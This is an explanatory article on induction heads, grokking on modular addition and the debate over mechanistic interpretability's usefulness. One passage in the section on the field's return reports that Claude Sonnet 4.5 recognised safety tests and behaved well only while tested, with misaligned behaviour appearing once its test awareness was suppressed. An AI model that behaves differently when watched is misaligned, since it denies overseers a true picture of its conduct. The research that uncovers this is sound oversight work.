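# Induction heads and grokking circuits: what two interpretability findings explained and what they changed

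## The two findings and how to judge their scientific return

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the parts inside a trained neural network to try to explain how it produces its outputs. Researchers often compare this to reverse engineering, because they are trying to recover something like source code for a finished program that never had any. Two results often come up when people ask whether the work is worthwhile. One links a component called an induction head to an abrupt improvement in how language models use earlier text to predict later text. The other comes from analysing small networks that memorise a set of sums and then, long afterwards, learn to add. Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses these two results as the first of three case studies to show that the field is fruitful.

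### Inside a language model

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The numbers that determine those operations are called weights, and training adjusts them. The network makes a prediction, a formula called the loss measures how far off it was, and an optimisation procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. A loss curve plots the loss against the amount of training. Researchers usually also save copies of the network at intervals, called checkpoints, so they can later examine it at earlier stages of training.

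A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The loss for a single prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Measured in nats, the loss is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which reads the lists and adds to them. Attention heads move information between tokens, and each head determines which earlier tokens to read from and what to copy from them. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token's list separately. Some experiments leave out the MLP layers because attention-only models are much easier to analyse. At the end, the model converts the last token's list into a score, called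 a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. To test a proposed circuit, researchers use ablation, which means removing or neutralising a part and seeing how the output changes. Millière and Buckner liken this to the study of brain lesions, and the results can be similarly hard to interpret, because networks tend to spread a piece of information over many units and one unit often serves several purposes. A behavioural test, by contrast, uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The loss curve counts as behavioural because the loss depends only on the model's predictions.

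### The two findings

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) followed 34 transformers through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Mrs" came before "Dursley" earlier in a story, the head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during one short stretch early in training, when the models also became much better at using earlier text. The change was big enough to leave a bump in the loss curve. One-layer models showed neither the heads nor the improvement. Olsson and colleagues called the stretch a phase change and proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. They rated their evidence for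 this proposal as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but medium and correlational in large models.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113: adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113 (100 plus 20 gives 7). The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those pairs right, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until around 10,000 epochs (full passes through the training data), when it rose to nearly 100%. Other researchers had reported this late generalisation, called grokking, in 2022, and Nanda and colleagues set out to explain it. They worked out which algorithm the finished network used, one that represents numbers by waves of a few "key frequencies", and used that knowledge to look back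 over the training run. They found that the network had been building the algorithm gradually, starting well before its accuracy on unseen pairs rose.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task, or at predicting a text, by using what is in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Following OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper, many researchers use the phrase to mean learning from worked examples. For instance, a prompt might give four English words with their French translations, then a fifth English word for the model to translate. Few-shot accuracy is how often the model answers correctly after such examples.

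Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much better a model predicts the later tokens of a passage than the early ones, which it usually does because it has more context. Their score, the token-loss difference, is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. By the 50th token, the language and the type of document are usually clear, and the 500th is near the end of the 512 tokens their models could take in. They acknowledged that the choice of positions was somewhat arbitrary and reported that other positions led to the same conclusions. After the phase change, the score was roughly 0.4 nats, which means the correct token was about one and a half times as likely at position 500 as at position 50, using a geometric average.

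The token-loss difference can be measured without choosing which tasks to test, but, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged, it does not isolate any particular ability. Real documents often repeat names and phrases, so a model that had learned only to repeat them could score well and still fail to work out what task a list of examples illustrates. The claim that induction heads explain in-context learning could therefore mean that they explain the token-loss difference or that they explain few-shot accuracy. An ablation that eliminates the token-loss difference might leave few-shot accuracy largely intact, which would support the first claim but not the second.

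### The dispute over the field's return

Casper (2023), in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, asked why such a popular field had not produced more tools that help with real problems. Casper granted that the work on modular addition left little room for doubt about how the network operates, but objected to the choice of task. Engineers use neural networks for problems whose solutions nobody can write down, and modular addition is not one of them. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, criticised both findings directly. Segerie argued that regular measurement of the loss and a test of copying random tokens had already exposed the sudden gain, and that interpretability added only that certain heads appeared at the same time. In the case of grokking, Segerie argued, researchers saw the phenomenon first and interpreted it afterwards. Hendrycks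 and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reject the programme more broadly. They regard neural networks as complex systems, like the weather, and doubt that terabytes of weights could ever be reduced to an explanation a person can hold in mind. Their article, in the online magazine AI Frontiers, calls the returns so far "roughly nonexistent". It cites five disappointing lines of work, but neither induction heads nor modular addition is among them.

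Defenders reply that this is basic science and that it is too early to judge it by its products. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Neel Nanda, an author of both papers, warned against being "too goal-directed" in basic science and expected much of the work to prove useful in ways nobody had planned. He gave grokking as an example, saying that he had set out to understand the finished network and the account of its training "just fell out". Millière and Buckner defend the work without relying on its future usefulness. They argue that two systems can give the same answers, one from memory and the other by a rule, and that tests of inputs and outputs are poor at telling them apart. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), accept exploratory work but want the field to keep track of what its insights allow people to do. They also point to a 2024 study of citations,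 which found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mainly for their ideas and seldom credit them with a change to training, architecture or evaluation.

Nanda's own judgement has shifted since then. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he recalled that the modular-addition result had particularly inspired him. The algorithm was unexpectedly elegant, and it made him think that researchers might understand everything important inside a model. He said that this ambition "just hasn't worked out very well". He had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". According to his profile at MATS, a research training programme, the change came in mid-2024, and he now does less basic science.

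By then Nanda was leading the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which made its change of direction public in December 2025. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets aside the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks, because progress had been disappointing and newer models allowed experiments on more pressing behaviour. Projects must now show results on a "proxy task", a measurable task that stands in for a longer-term safety goal. The main example is an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in tests because it was good at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in the model's internal activity between two contrasting prompts and subtracted it from its activity while the tests ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to about 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*,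 a talk from the same week, Nanda (2025) said that ambitious reverse-engineering had been no use for that job.

The statement is relevant to the two findings mostly because of its position on small models. The team does not trust toy models or tiny language models to be useful settings, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that will not carry over to larger systems. It will still back such projects, but it wants a more convincing case for them. This plainly applies to a network that only adds numbers modulo 113. The team is divided on curiosity-driven research but agrees that some part of the field should go on doing it. One reader replied beneath the statement that Newton and Darwin could hardly have named the benefits of their theories in advance. Nanda has given up the hope, extrapolated from the two results, that a full account of a small network would lead to a nearly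 full account of a large one. The statement does not retract either result.

### Five questions for each case

People on different sides of this dispute often answer different questions. Segerie asks what looking inside the model added to behavioural tests, while Casper asks what engineers can do with the resulting knowledge. A finding can be correct without changing anyone's practice, or it can lead to a useful design and later turn out to be only half right. It therefore helps to ask the following questions about each finding separately.

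1. Did the internal account reveal something that loss curves and behavioural tests did not? While accuracy on unseen sums was still low, two measures that Nanda and colleagues built from the key frequencies were already improving steadily.

2. Did it predict anything in advance? Olsson and colleagues reasoned that a one-layer model, which normally shows no jump in the token-loss difference, would show one after a small design change that lets a single head do the work of an induction head, and it did.

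3. Did intervening on the mechanism have the expected effect? When Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies, the network's performance fell to chance, whereas removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly.

4. Did the account survive rival explanations? Something else that forms in the same stretch of training as induction heads could be responsible for the better use of context, and Olsson and colleagues could not exclude this for large models.

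5. Did later practice depend on the finding, or would people have done the same thing anyway? Orgad and colleagues, who define an action as a decision that people would not otherwise have taken, credit induction heads with directly influencing the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, but its designers might have arrived at the same feature by another route.

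## How an induction head works in a two-layer model

Researchers at Anthropic worked out how induction heads operate a few months before they published the paper on the phase change. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained transformers with zero, one and two layers of attention and tried to explain the models' predictions directly from the weights. They left out the MLP layers, a big simplification because those layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer.

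### Where a head looks and what it copies

Suppose an attention head is processing the token at position i, whose list of numbers is x_i. It multiplies x_i by a matrix of weights, W_Q, to get a query. It multiplies the list of each token j, up to and including i, by another matrix, W_K, to get a key. The score for token j is the dot product of the query and that key: the head multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. The head turns the scores into shares of attention, A_ij, in the same way that a model turns logits into probabilities. Finally, the head multiplies each token's list by two more matrices, W_V and W_O, weights the result by the token's share of attention, and adds the sum to x_i. In symbols:

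score(i, j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

addition to x_i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

A head's query and key matrices only act together, as do its value and output matrices, so Elhage and colleagues divided each head into two circuits. The QK circuit maps a pair of tokens to an attention score, which determines which tokens the head attends to. The OV circuit maps an attended token to its effect on the logits, which determines what the head copies.

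In a one-layer model, each circuit is equivalent to a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives each table 2.5 billion entries, but the largest entries are often easy to interpret. They amount to what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, rules in which a token anywhere earlier in the text and the current token together make a third token more likely to come next. For example, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" raise the probability of "nes", because Israel's parliament is the Knesset.

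The tables also explain some odd mistakes. A head that has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Its QK circuit links "keep" to "in" and "at", its OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and neither circuit can represent which preposition belongs with which noun.

Most heads in the one-layer models devoted much of their capacity to copying, in which attending to a token makes the same token more likely to come next. To detect copying without reading the billions of entries in the OV table, Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. In the OV table, a positive eigenvalue roughly corresponds to a group of tokens that raise one another's logits. A random matrix tends to have as many positive eigenvalues as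 negative ones, so a large majority of positive ones suggests copying. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying.

The test is good evidence but not proof. Positive eigenvalues only guarantee copying on average, because a table's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal, which contains each token's effect on its own logit. For example, a two-token table with rows (−1, −4) and (3, 6) has eigenvalues of 2 and 3, but its first token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this problem and kept the measure because it agreed with their inspection of the weights.

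### The circuit on one sentence

In this example, each word is a single token, and the text so far is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". A two-layer model can predict "Sally" in three steps.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and adds a record of that token to the current token's list. The list for "Sally" now also contains the information "preceded by Aunt", and the list for the first "Aunt" contains "preceded by visiting".

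2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the final "Aunt" and compares it with keys built from those records. The best match is at "Sally". The first "Aunt" does not match, because its record is of "visiting".

3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token it has found, which raises the logit for "Sally".

If the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and contributes almost nothing.

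The second step depends on what Elhage and colleagues call K-composition, in which a later head builds its keys from an earlier head's output. (Q-composition and V-composition are the equivalents for queries and values.) Ordinarily, the attention score between the current position i and an earlier position j depends on the tokens at i and j. K-composition through a previous-token head adds a term of the form t_iᵀ W t_(j−1), where t stands for a token and W is the product of the matrices along the path. This term compares the current token with the token just before position j. If W gives high values to identical tokens, the head attends to the position just after the current token's previous occurrence.

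This account implies that an induction head should have mostly positive eigenvalues in both W, which does the matching, and the OV circuit, which does the copying. All the induction heads in the two-layer model were at the positive extreme on both measures. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, which raised the question of circularity, but they pointed out that strong composition could just as easily have produced negative eigenvalues. They also gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together is no help, and the heads still attended to the right places.

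### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, every key comes straight from the token at its own position, because no information has yet moved between tokens. The key for "Sally" is the same whether "Aunt" or "Uncle" came before it. The next word should be "Sally" in "Aunt Sally met Uncle Bob. Aunt" and "Bob" in "Aunt Bob met Uncle Sally. Aunt". Without position information, a single layer has the same keys and values in both texts, so it must make the same prediction. Position information can favour a name that appears early or late in the text, but it does not show which word came before the name.

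Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a more general limit in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. The task is to output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. Suppose a one-layer transformer has h heads and represents each token as a list of m numbers, each stored with p bits of precision. To solve the task for texts of n tokens, the product h × m × p must grow at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads and a fixed list size, and its precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of n.

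The proof uses a communication problem between two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a string of k bits, Bob has the number of the bit he wants, and only Alice can send a message. Since she does not know which bit Bob wants, she must send at least k bits. The two then build a text in which Alice's bits alternate with markers from Bob. He places a question mark before the bit he wants and a zero before each of the others, and the text ends with another question mark. A model that solves the induction task will output the bit Bob wants. But a head in a one-layer model only computes a weighted average over tokens, so Alice can add up her own tokens' contributions and send Bob the totals, which take roughly h × m × p bits. Bob can work out the model's output from these totals, so h × m × p cannot be much smaller than k.

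The theorem therefore leaves an exception for very wide layers, which can carry enough of the text to the final position for a later step to look up the answer there. Because it concerns how size must grow with length, it does not settle the matter for every small model. A typical model in the 2021 study had 12 heads and 768 numbers per token. Multiplying these figures by 16 bits per number gives about 147,000, far more than the 2,048 tokens the model could take in. However, the theorem allows the final decoding step to be arbitrarily complex, while an attention-only model has just one matrix multiplication at that point. Sanford and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which one-layer transformers were difficult to train on the task but two-layer transformers succeeded. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are also enough when the head has to match any fixed number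 of preceding tokens instead of one.

### A second mechanism in GPT-2

Two layers can also produce the same behaviour through "pointer arithmetic", which uses the positions of tokens. Olsson and colleagues reported evidence that GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, has induction heads that work this way. In the example sentence, the first "Aunt" is the fifth token, counting punctuation. An early head attends from the final "Aunt" back to the first one and copies its position, 5. The induction head adds one, attends to position 6 and copies "Sally". This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's information goes into the query.

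In a set of exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where Anthropic published both papers, readers write out the weights for each mechanism by hand. Adding one to a position is easy. GPT-2-style models can encode position n as pairs of numbers, cos(αn) and sin(αn), for several values of α. Each pair is a point on a circle, and a fixed matrix can move the position forward by one token by rotating each point by its angle α. This mechanism requires positions to be present in the token lists that heads copy from. The models in the 2021 study could not use it because they supplied positions only to queries and keys, as do models with rotary position encoding, a popular later method.

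### How complete the explanation was

Olsson and colleagues described the 2021 work as a near-complete account of how these small models function. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tested part of that account quantitatively in *Causal Scrubbing: Results on Induction Heads*. In causal scrubbing, researchers make a claim about which information a part of the network uses, then replace all the other information reaching that part with information from an unrelated text. If the claim is right, the model should predict as well as before.

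The experiment used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, two of which looked like induction heads. It measured the model's loss after tokens for which repetition is often a useful guide to the next token. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when both induction heads received an unrelated text. The difference, 0.053, is the effect to explain. An explanation that preserves all of the heads' usefulness recovers 100% of this difference, and one that preserves none recovers 0%.

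The simple story recovered 35%. Its three parts did better separately. Restricting what the heads copy to the token itself recovered 90%, restricting the keys to the record from the previous-token head recovered 79%, and restricting the query to the current token recovered 51%. The OV half of the explanation was therefore close to right, and most of the trouble was in how the heads decide where to look. The Redwood researchers then added detail in stages:

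| Account of the induction heads' inputs | Effect recovered |
|---|---|
| Simple story | 35% |
| Also includes the usual output of all first-layer heads when they attend to the current or previous token | 62% |
| Also allows matching on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Also treats three first-layer heads as if they always attended to the current token | 86% |
| Also includes a rule for when the previous-token head looks elsewhere, for example around quotation marks | 89% |

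The first addition made the largest difference but barely changes the algorithm. Many first-layer heads partly attend to the current token and so add a transformed copy of it to that token's list, and the induction heads had learned to use that copy as well as the original. Matching on several tokens changes the algorithm more, because the head then responds more strongly when a longer stretch of text repeats.

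Neither change contradicts the 2021 paper, which called its mechanism the "minimal" one and said that other models matched tokens further back. When the Redwood researchers asked some of the people behind the induction-head work to guess how much the simple account would recover, their guesses were roughly right. However, the 2021 team misjudged its own example because a bug in its software had hidden some of the connections between heads. A later correction showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

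Redwood researchers Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues also tested a two-layer model of the same design in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). They used a stricter measure that included all tokens and counted every change in the loss on each one, whether up or down. By this measure, the simple explanation accounted for 28.2% of the heads' effect. Extending the explanation to include attention to the current token and longer matches raised this to 55.2%. Much of the remainder came from a behaviour other than induction in one of the two heads, which the researchers called parroting. The head raised the probability of certain earlier tokens, such as names, whether or not the current token had come before them. Including parroting in the explanation raised the share to 73.5%.

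Another difficulty is that each head can carry only limited information. *How Do Induction Heads Actually Work in Transformers With Finite Capacity?*, a LessWrong post, notes that a head in one two-layer model has to pass whatever it copies through just 32 numbers, which seems too few to specify exactly which token in the vocabulary it copied. In tests on random tokens, induction worked for nearly all of them but was much stronger for some than for others. It also raised the probability of tokens that the model represents similarly to the correct one. The post proposes two detailed mechanisms for fitting the information through, but neither matched the results well.

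The basic steps of the two-layer circuit reappear in a much larger model, but they are far from a full description of what it does. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on the "Aunt Sally" sentence. They found heads that copied information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", recording that the previous token was "Aunt". Other heads then attended from the final "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because their queries matched keys marking the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed that information from the keys of between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and suggested generic names for an aunt. On a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", matching "Mary" with "the token after Mary" was one of several interactions operating in parallel.

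### What the weights added to a test of copying

A simple behavioural test for induction is to give the model a random sequence twice and check whether it predicts the second copy better than the first. This test can show that a model copies, but it cannot distinguish K-composition from pointer arithmetic, because both produce the right token. It also cannot reveal the contribution of the previous-token head, which does the same thing whether or not anything repeats. Even a researcher who could see where every head attends might overlook that contribution. Elhage and colleagues found the connection between the previous-token head and the induction head by multiplying the two heads' weights together.

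That method did not extend easily to large models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues' 2022 study identified induction heads by where they attend and what they copy on repeated random tokens. This approach shows what each head does, but leaves open how the head does it.

The weights also explained why one-layer models are worse than two-layer models at repeating random text. In a one-layer model, a token's key cannot reflect the token before it. Behavioural tests on models of several depths would have shown the weakness, but a researcher might have blamed the models' smaller size or tried training them for longer. Olsson and colleagues based their prediction about one-layer models on this limitation of the keys, and tested it by supplying only the missing information through "smeared" keys.

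## The sudden change in training linked to induction heads

For models too large to explain from their weights, Olsson and colleagues relied on indirect evidence. They followed models through training, changed the design of some and removed heads from others. They proposed that induction heads in large models match similar tokens as well as identical ones, and that this looser matching produces most of the token-loss difference in transformers of every size.

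### The models and measurements

The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLP layers. The researchers trained them on about 10 billion tokens of web pages, books and code, and saved 200 checkpoints of each. The six "full-scale" models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, with only 14 or 15 checkpoints each. The remaining models either had a modified architecture or were trained only on books. The researchers trained each of the 34 models once.

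Olsson and colleagues tested every checkpoint on the same 10,000 passages, each 512 tokens long, although the models could read up to 8,192 tokens at a time. They picked one token at random from each passage and recorded every checkpoint's loss on it, which gave them a list of 10,000 losses per checkpoint. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of lists varies most, to plot each checkpoint as a point on a two-dimensional map. They called this method per-token loss analysis. A model's checkpoints trace a path across the map as its predictions change, and two models that make similar predictions sit close together even if their weights are very different.

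The researchers also scored each head on prefix matching and copying. For prefix matching, they repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and measured the average share of attention the head gave to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. The copying score, from −1 to 1, measured how much the head raised the logit of the token it attended to. An induction head had to do well on both. In the small attention-only models, both scores agreed well with the corresponding properties of the weights.

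### What changed during the window

In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference was below 0.15 nats at about 2.5 billion training tokens. By 5 billion it was around 0.4, and stayed there. For the large models, this window covered perhaps 1–2% of training. In the small models the change came somewhat earlier, at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. Before the change, the loss largely stopped falling after about the 50th token of a passage, so the models gained little from additional context. Afterwards, the loss kept falling beyond that point in the passage.

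In the same period of training, the prefix-matching scores of some heads also rose abruptly, and the models' paths on the map of predictions turned sharply. The loss curve, which otherwise fell more and more slowly, briefly steepened and left a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

A bump in the loss curve is notable because the curve averages over every kind of token. An ability such as arithmetic affects so few tokens that the curve would not show when the model acquired it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the overall loss curve the crudest instrument for detecting such transitions and warn that a model can change while the curve stays smooth.

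Olsson and colleagues compared each model's losses on the opening of the first Harry Potter book before and after the window to see which predictions had changed. Most of the changes involved repetition. The models became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A general improvement in language ability would not explain this mistake, but copying from earlier text would.

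The training schedule is unlikely to have caused the sudden change. The researchers reduced weight decay at about 5 billion tokens, after the change in the small models was over. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was still rising when the change began in these models and kept rising until 1.5 billion tokens. But the one-layer models followed the same schedule and did not show the sudden change.

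The change was also less sudden inside the network than in its outputs. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then common longer phrases. During this second stage, between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that would later make up the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same parts of the token lists, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or in where those heads attended. Previous-token heads took shape over the next 2,000 steps. The induction heads then formed, and the token-loss difference rose, between steps 8,500 and 17,000.

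### Six arguments of unequal strength

Events can coincide without sharing a cause, so Olsson and colleagues offered six arguments and graded each one. Where the table shows two grades, the first is for the claim that induction heads account for some of the token-loss difference, and the second is for the claim that they account for most of it.

| Argument | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
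|---|---|---|---|
| The heads form when the token-loss difference jumps | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Medium / medium |
| An architectural change that helps the heads form also shifts the jump | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Weak / weak |
| Removing the heads greatly reduces the token-loss difference | Strong / strong | Strong / medium | No evidence |
| Some induction heads also match abstract patterns | Not graded | Not graded | Plausibility only |
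| The known mechanism ought to help with later tokens | Strong / weak | Strong / not graded | Medium / not graded |
| Large models look like small ones on the same measurements | Not applicable | Not applicable | Analogy only |

For large models, then, the best evidence that induction heads do most of the work is that they appear at the right time.

### Smeared keys

The architectural experiment gave models the one thing that a single layer lacks, keys that reflect the previous token. Olsson and colleagues blended each token's key with the key of its predecessor:

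new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

k_j is the ordinary key of the token at position j. Each head has its own number α, learned in training, which σ converts into a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is 1, the head works normally, and if it is 0, each position's key is replaced by the previous token's key. In the "Aunt Sally" sentence, the head would then find the key for "Aunt" at the position of "Sally". The values are not blended, so the head would still copy "Sally", which means a single layer can do what previously took two.

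If the hypothesis was right, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the jump, and deeper models might show it earlier because they would no longer have to build a previous-token head first. If induction heads were only one of several causes, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. With smeared keys, one-layer models did show the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than ordinary models trained in the same way.

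Barez and colleagues explain that ablating a head in a finished model shows that the model depends on it at that point in training, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. This experiment adds evidence about the cause, because smeared keys change the conditions under which the head forms, and the ability's development shifts with the head's formation.

Still, the intervention could also help mechanisms other than induction, because a head with smeared keys can attend to any token based on the one before it, whether or not anything repeats. The technical details list smeared-key models with only one and two layers, so the "weak" grade for large models is based on extrapolation. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large token-loss difference, but accepted that bigger models might have other mechanisms.

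### Removing heads

The researchers regarded ablation as their strongest evidence by far. They did more than 50,000 ablations on the small models, each removing one head from one checkpoint. For each ablation, they first ran the model normally and recorded where every head attended. Then they ran it again with one head's output set to zero, keeping the other heads' attention as recorded.

This procedure removes the content a head passes on but preserves its effect on where later heads attend. A previous-token head can therefore seem unimportant in these tests even though induction depends on it, because the induction head still attends to the right position.

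In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the window until the end of training. Removing most other heads increased this difference. Olsson and colleagues explained that a model can predict some tokens either from its general knowledge of language or from the earlier text. When removing a head damages the general knowledge, the earlier text can improve predictions more, so the difference rises even though the model gets worse overall.

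They also tested whether removing a head reversed the change that took place during the window. Let L stand for a checkpoint's list of 10,000 losses. The direction of the change is

d = (L_end − L_start) / ‖L_end − L_start‖

where the denominator scales the list to length 1. The effect of removing a head, measured along that direction, is d · (L_without head − L_with head). For induction heads this number was negative, so removing one partly undid the change.

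Two heads were exceptions. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that was not an induction head had an effect similar to removing an induction head. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads changed the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from removing the others. The researchers listed both results as unexplained.

Ablation is easier to interpret in attention-only models, where the final logits are close to a simple sum of the heads' contributions. In models with MLP layers, removing a head can disrupt a later unit that depends only on the head's typical output, which makes the head look more important than it is. A unit may also draw on two heads but work well enough with either one, in which case neither looks important. The researchers therefore considered the ablations decisive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context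 learning in attention-only models, but only suggestive evidence in models with MLPs.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of the full-scale models. A larger model has more heads to remove and each run takes more compute, so by the paper's estimate the total compute grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. At that rate, ablating the 13-billion-parameter model would have taken about 10,000 times as much compute as ablating the 13-million-parameter one.

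In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) later ran ablations in models with 3 billion parameters. They compared an ordinary transformer with a "grown" one, which starts shallow and duplicates some of its layers during training, and a "looped" one, which passes its input through the same layers more than once. Removing the heads that ranked highest for induction raised the loss on later tokens more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. This is causal evidence that such heads help predict later tokens in models of that size, but it does not establish that they account for most of the token-loss difference. The result also suggests that their importance depends on how the model is built.

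### Can induction heads do more than copy?

Induction heads would be unlikely to explain most of what a large model gains from context if they could only repeat exact sequences. Olsson and colleagues therefore searched their 40-layer model for heads that copied random sequences and also did something more sophisticated.

The researchers described three induction heads. One repeated names and phrases from earlier in the text. Another helped with translation. When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, this head attended to the earlier version's equivalent of the next word, even when the word order differed. It had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20, and it did not always raise the logit of the right word directly. The researchers guessed that later layers had to process its output.

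The third head worked on lists in which each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for that combination of categories. For example, "June lion" was labelled 0 and "blue cherry" 3. When the model predicted the number, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same combination. Attention spread evenly across all earlier lines would have given about 25%, since there were four combinations in random order. The head often ignored lines that shared a word with the current one but had a different combination of categories.

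These heads show that one component can do both jobs. The researchers searched for such heads and reported a few good examples, so the results do not show how common they are. The researchers also could not trace the mechanism in a model with so many MLP layers. They suggested that the same circuit might match more abstract information, such as a representation shared by an English word and its French equivalent.

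A similar argument comes from how induction heads work. They search earlier text for a comparable case and copy what came next, so they should do better as the text gets longer and gives them more cases to choose from. They therefore almost certainly contribute to the token-loss difference, but this argument doesn't show how much. The researchers could go a little further for two-layer attention-only models, where the only other candidates they could see were simple copying heads. Those are an unlikely explanation, because one-layer models have them too and show no jump.

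### How far the evidence reaches

The last argument concerns whether results from small models carry over to large ones. Small and large models looked alike on every measurement that Olsson and colleagues made on both. They had the same jump, of about the same size, and followed similar paths on the map of predictions. The researchers would have expected to see some sign of it if large models worked differently.

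"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also suggests that the sudden change may happen when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers. Induction heads are one example of such a combination, and many other kinds might form at the same time. Large models have many more heads, so they could form kinds that small models have no room for. Above a certain size, these other heads might together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do, and the measurements of timing would be the same.

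Later work ruled out this possibility in a very simple case. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a minimal transformer to 19 effective parameters. Three of them grew large during training, and together they make up an induction head. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the head still emerged, slightly sooner than before, so nothing else had to form alongside it. In a model with thousands of heads, many more things could form at the same time.

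The timing is much less precise in the full-scale models. Their checkpoints were saved at doubling intervals, at roughly 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens for models of up to 16 layers. Only one of these falls inside the window, so two changes could have happened a billion tokens apart and still have looked simultaneous. The small models had a checkpoint about every 50 million tokens, which is frequent enough to separate such changes.

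All models trained on a given dataset also saw the same examples in the same order, so something in a particular stretch of the data could have made them change at the same point in training. The small models trained only on books went through the same change, which counts against this explanation, but there was no equivalent check for the large models. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they repeated their training run from different random starting points, although again only with a small model.

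The conclusion is also limited because all the ablations concern the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues did not systematically measure few-shot accuracy, which later experiments found depends mainly on other heads.

### A score that hardly varies

After the window, the token-loss difference was about 0.4 nats in nearly every model, whether it had two layers or 13 billion parameters, and whether it had just gone through the change or had trained for much longer. This puzzled the researchers, who had expected larger models to make better use of context.

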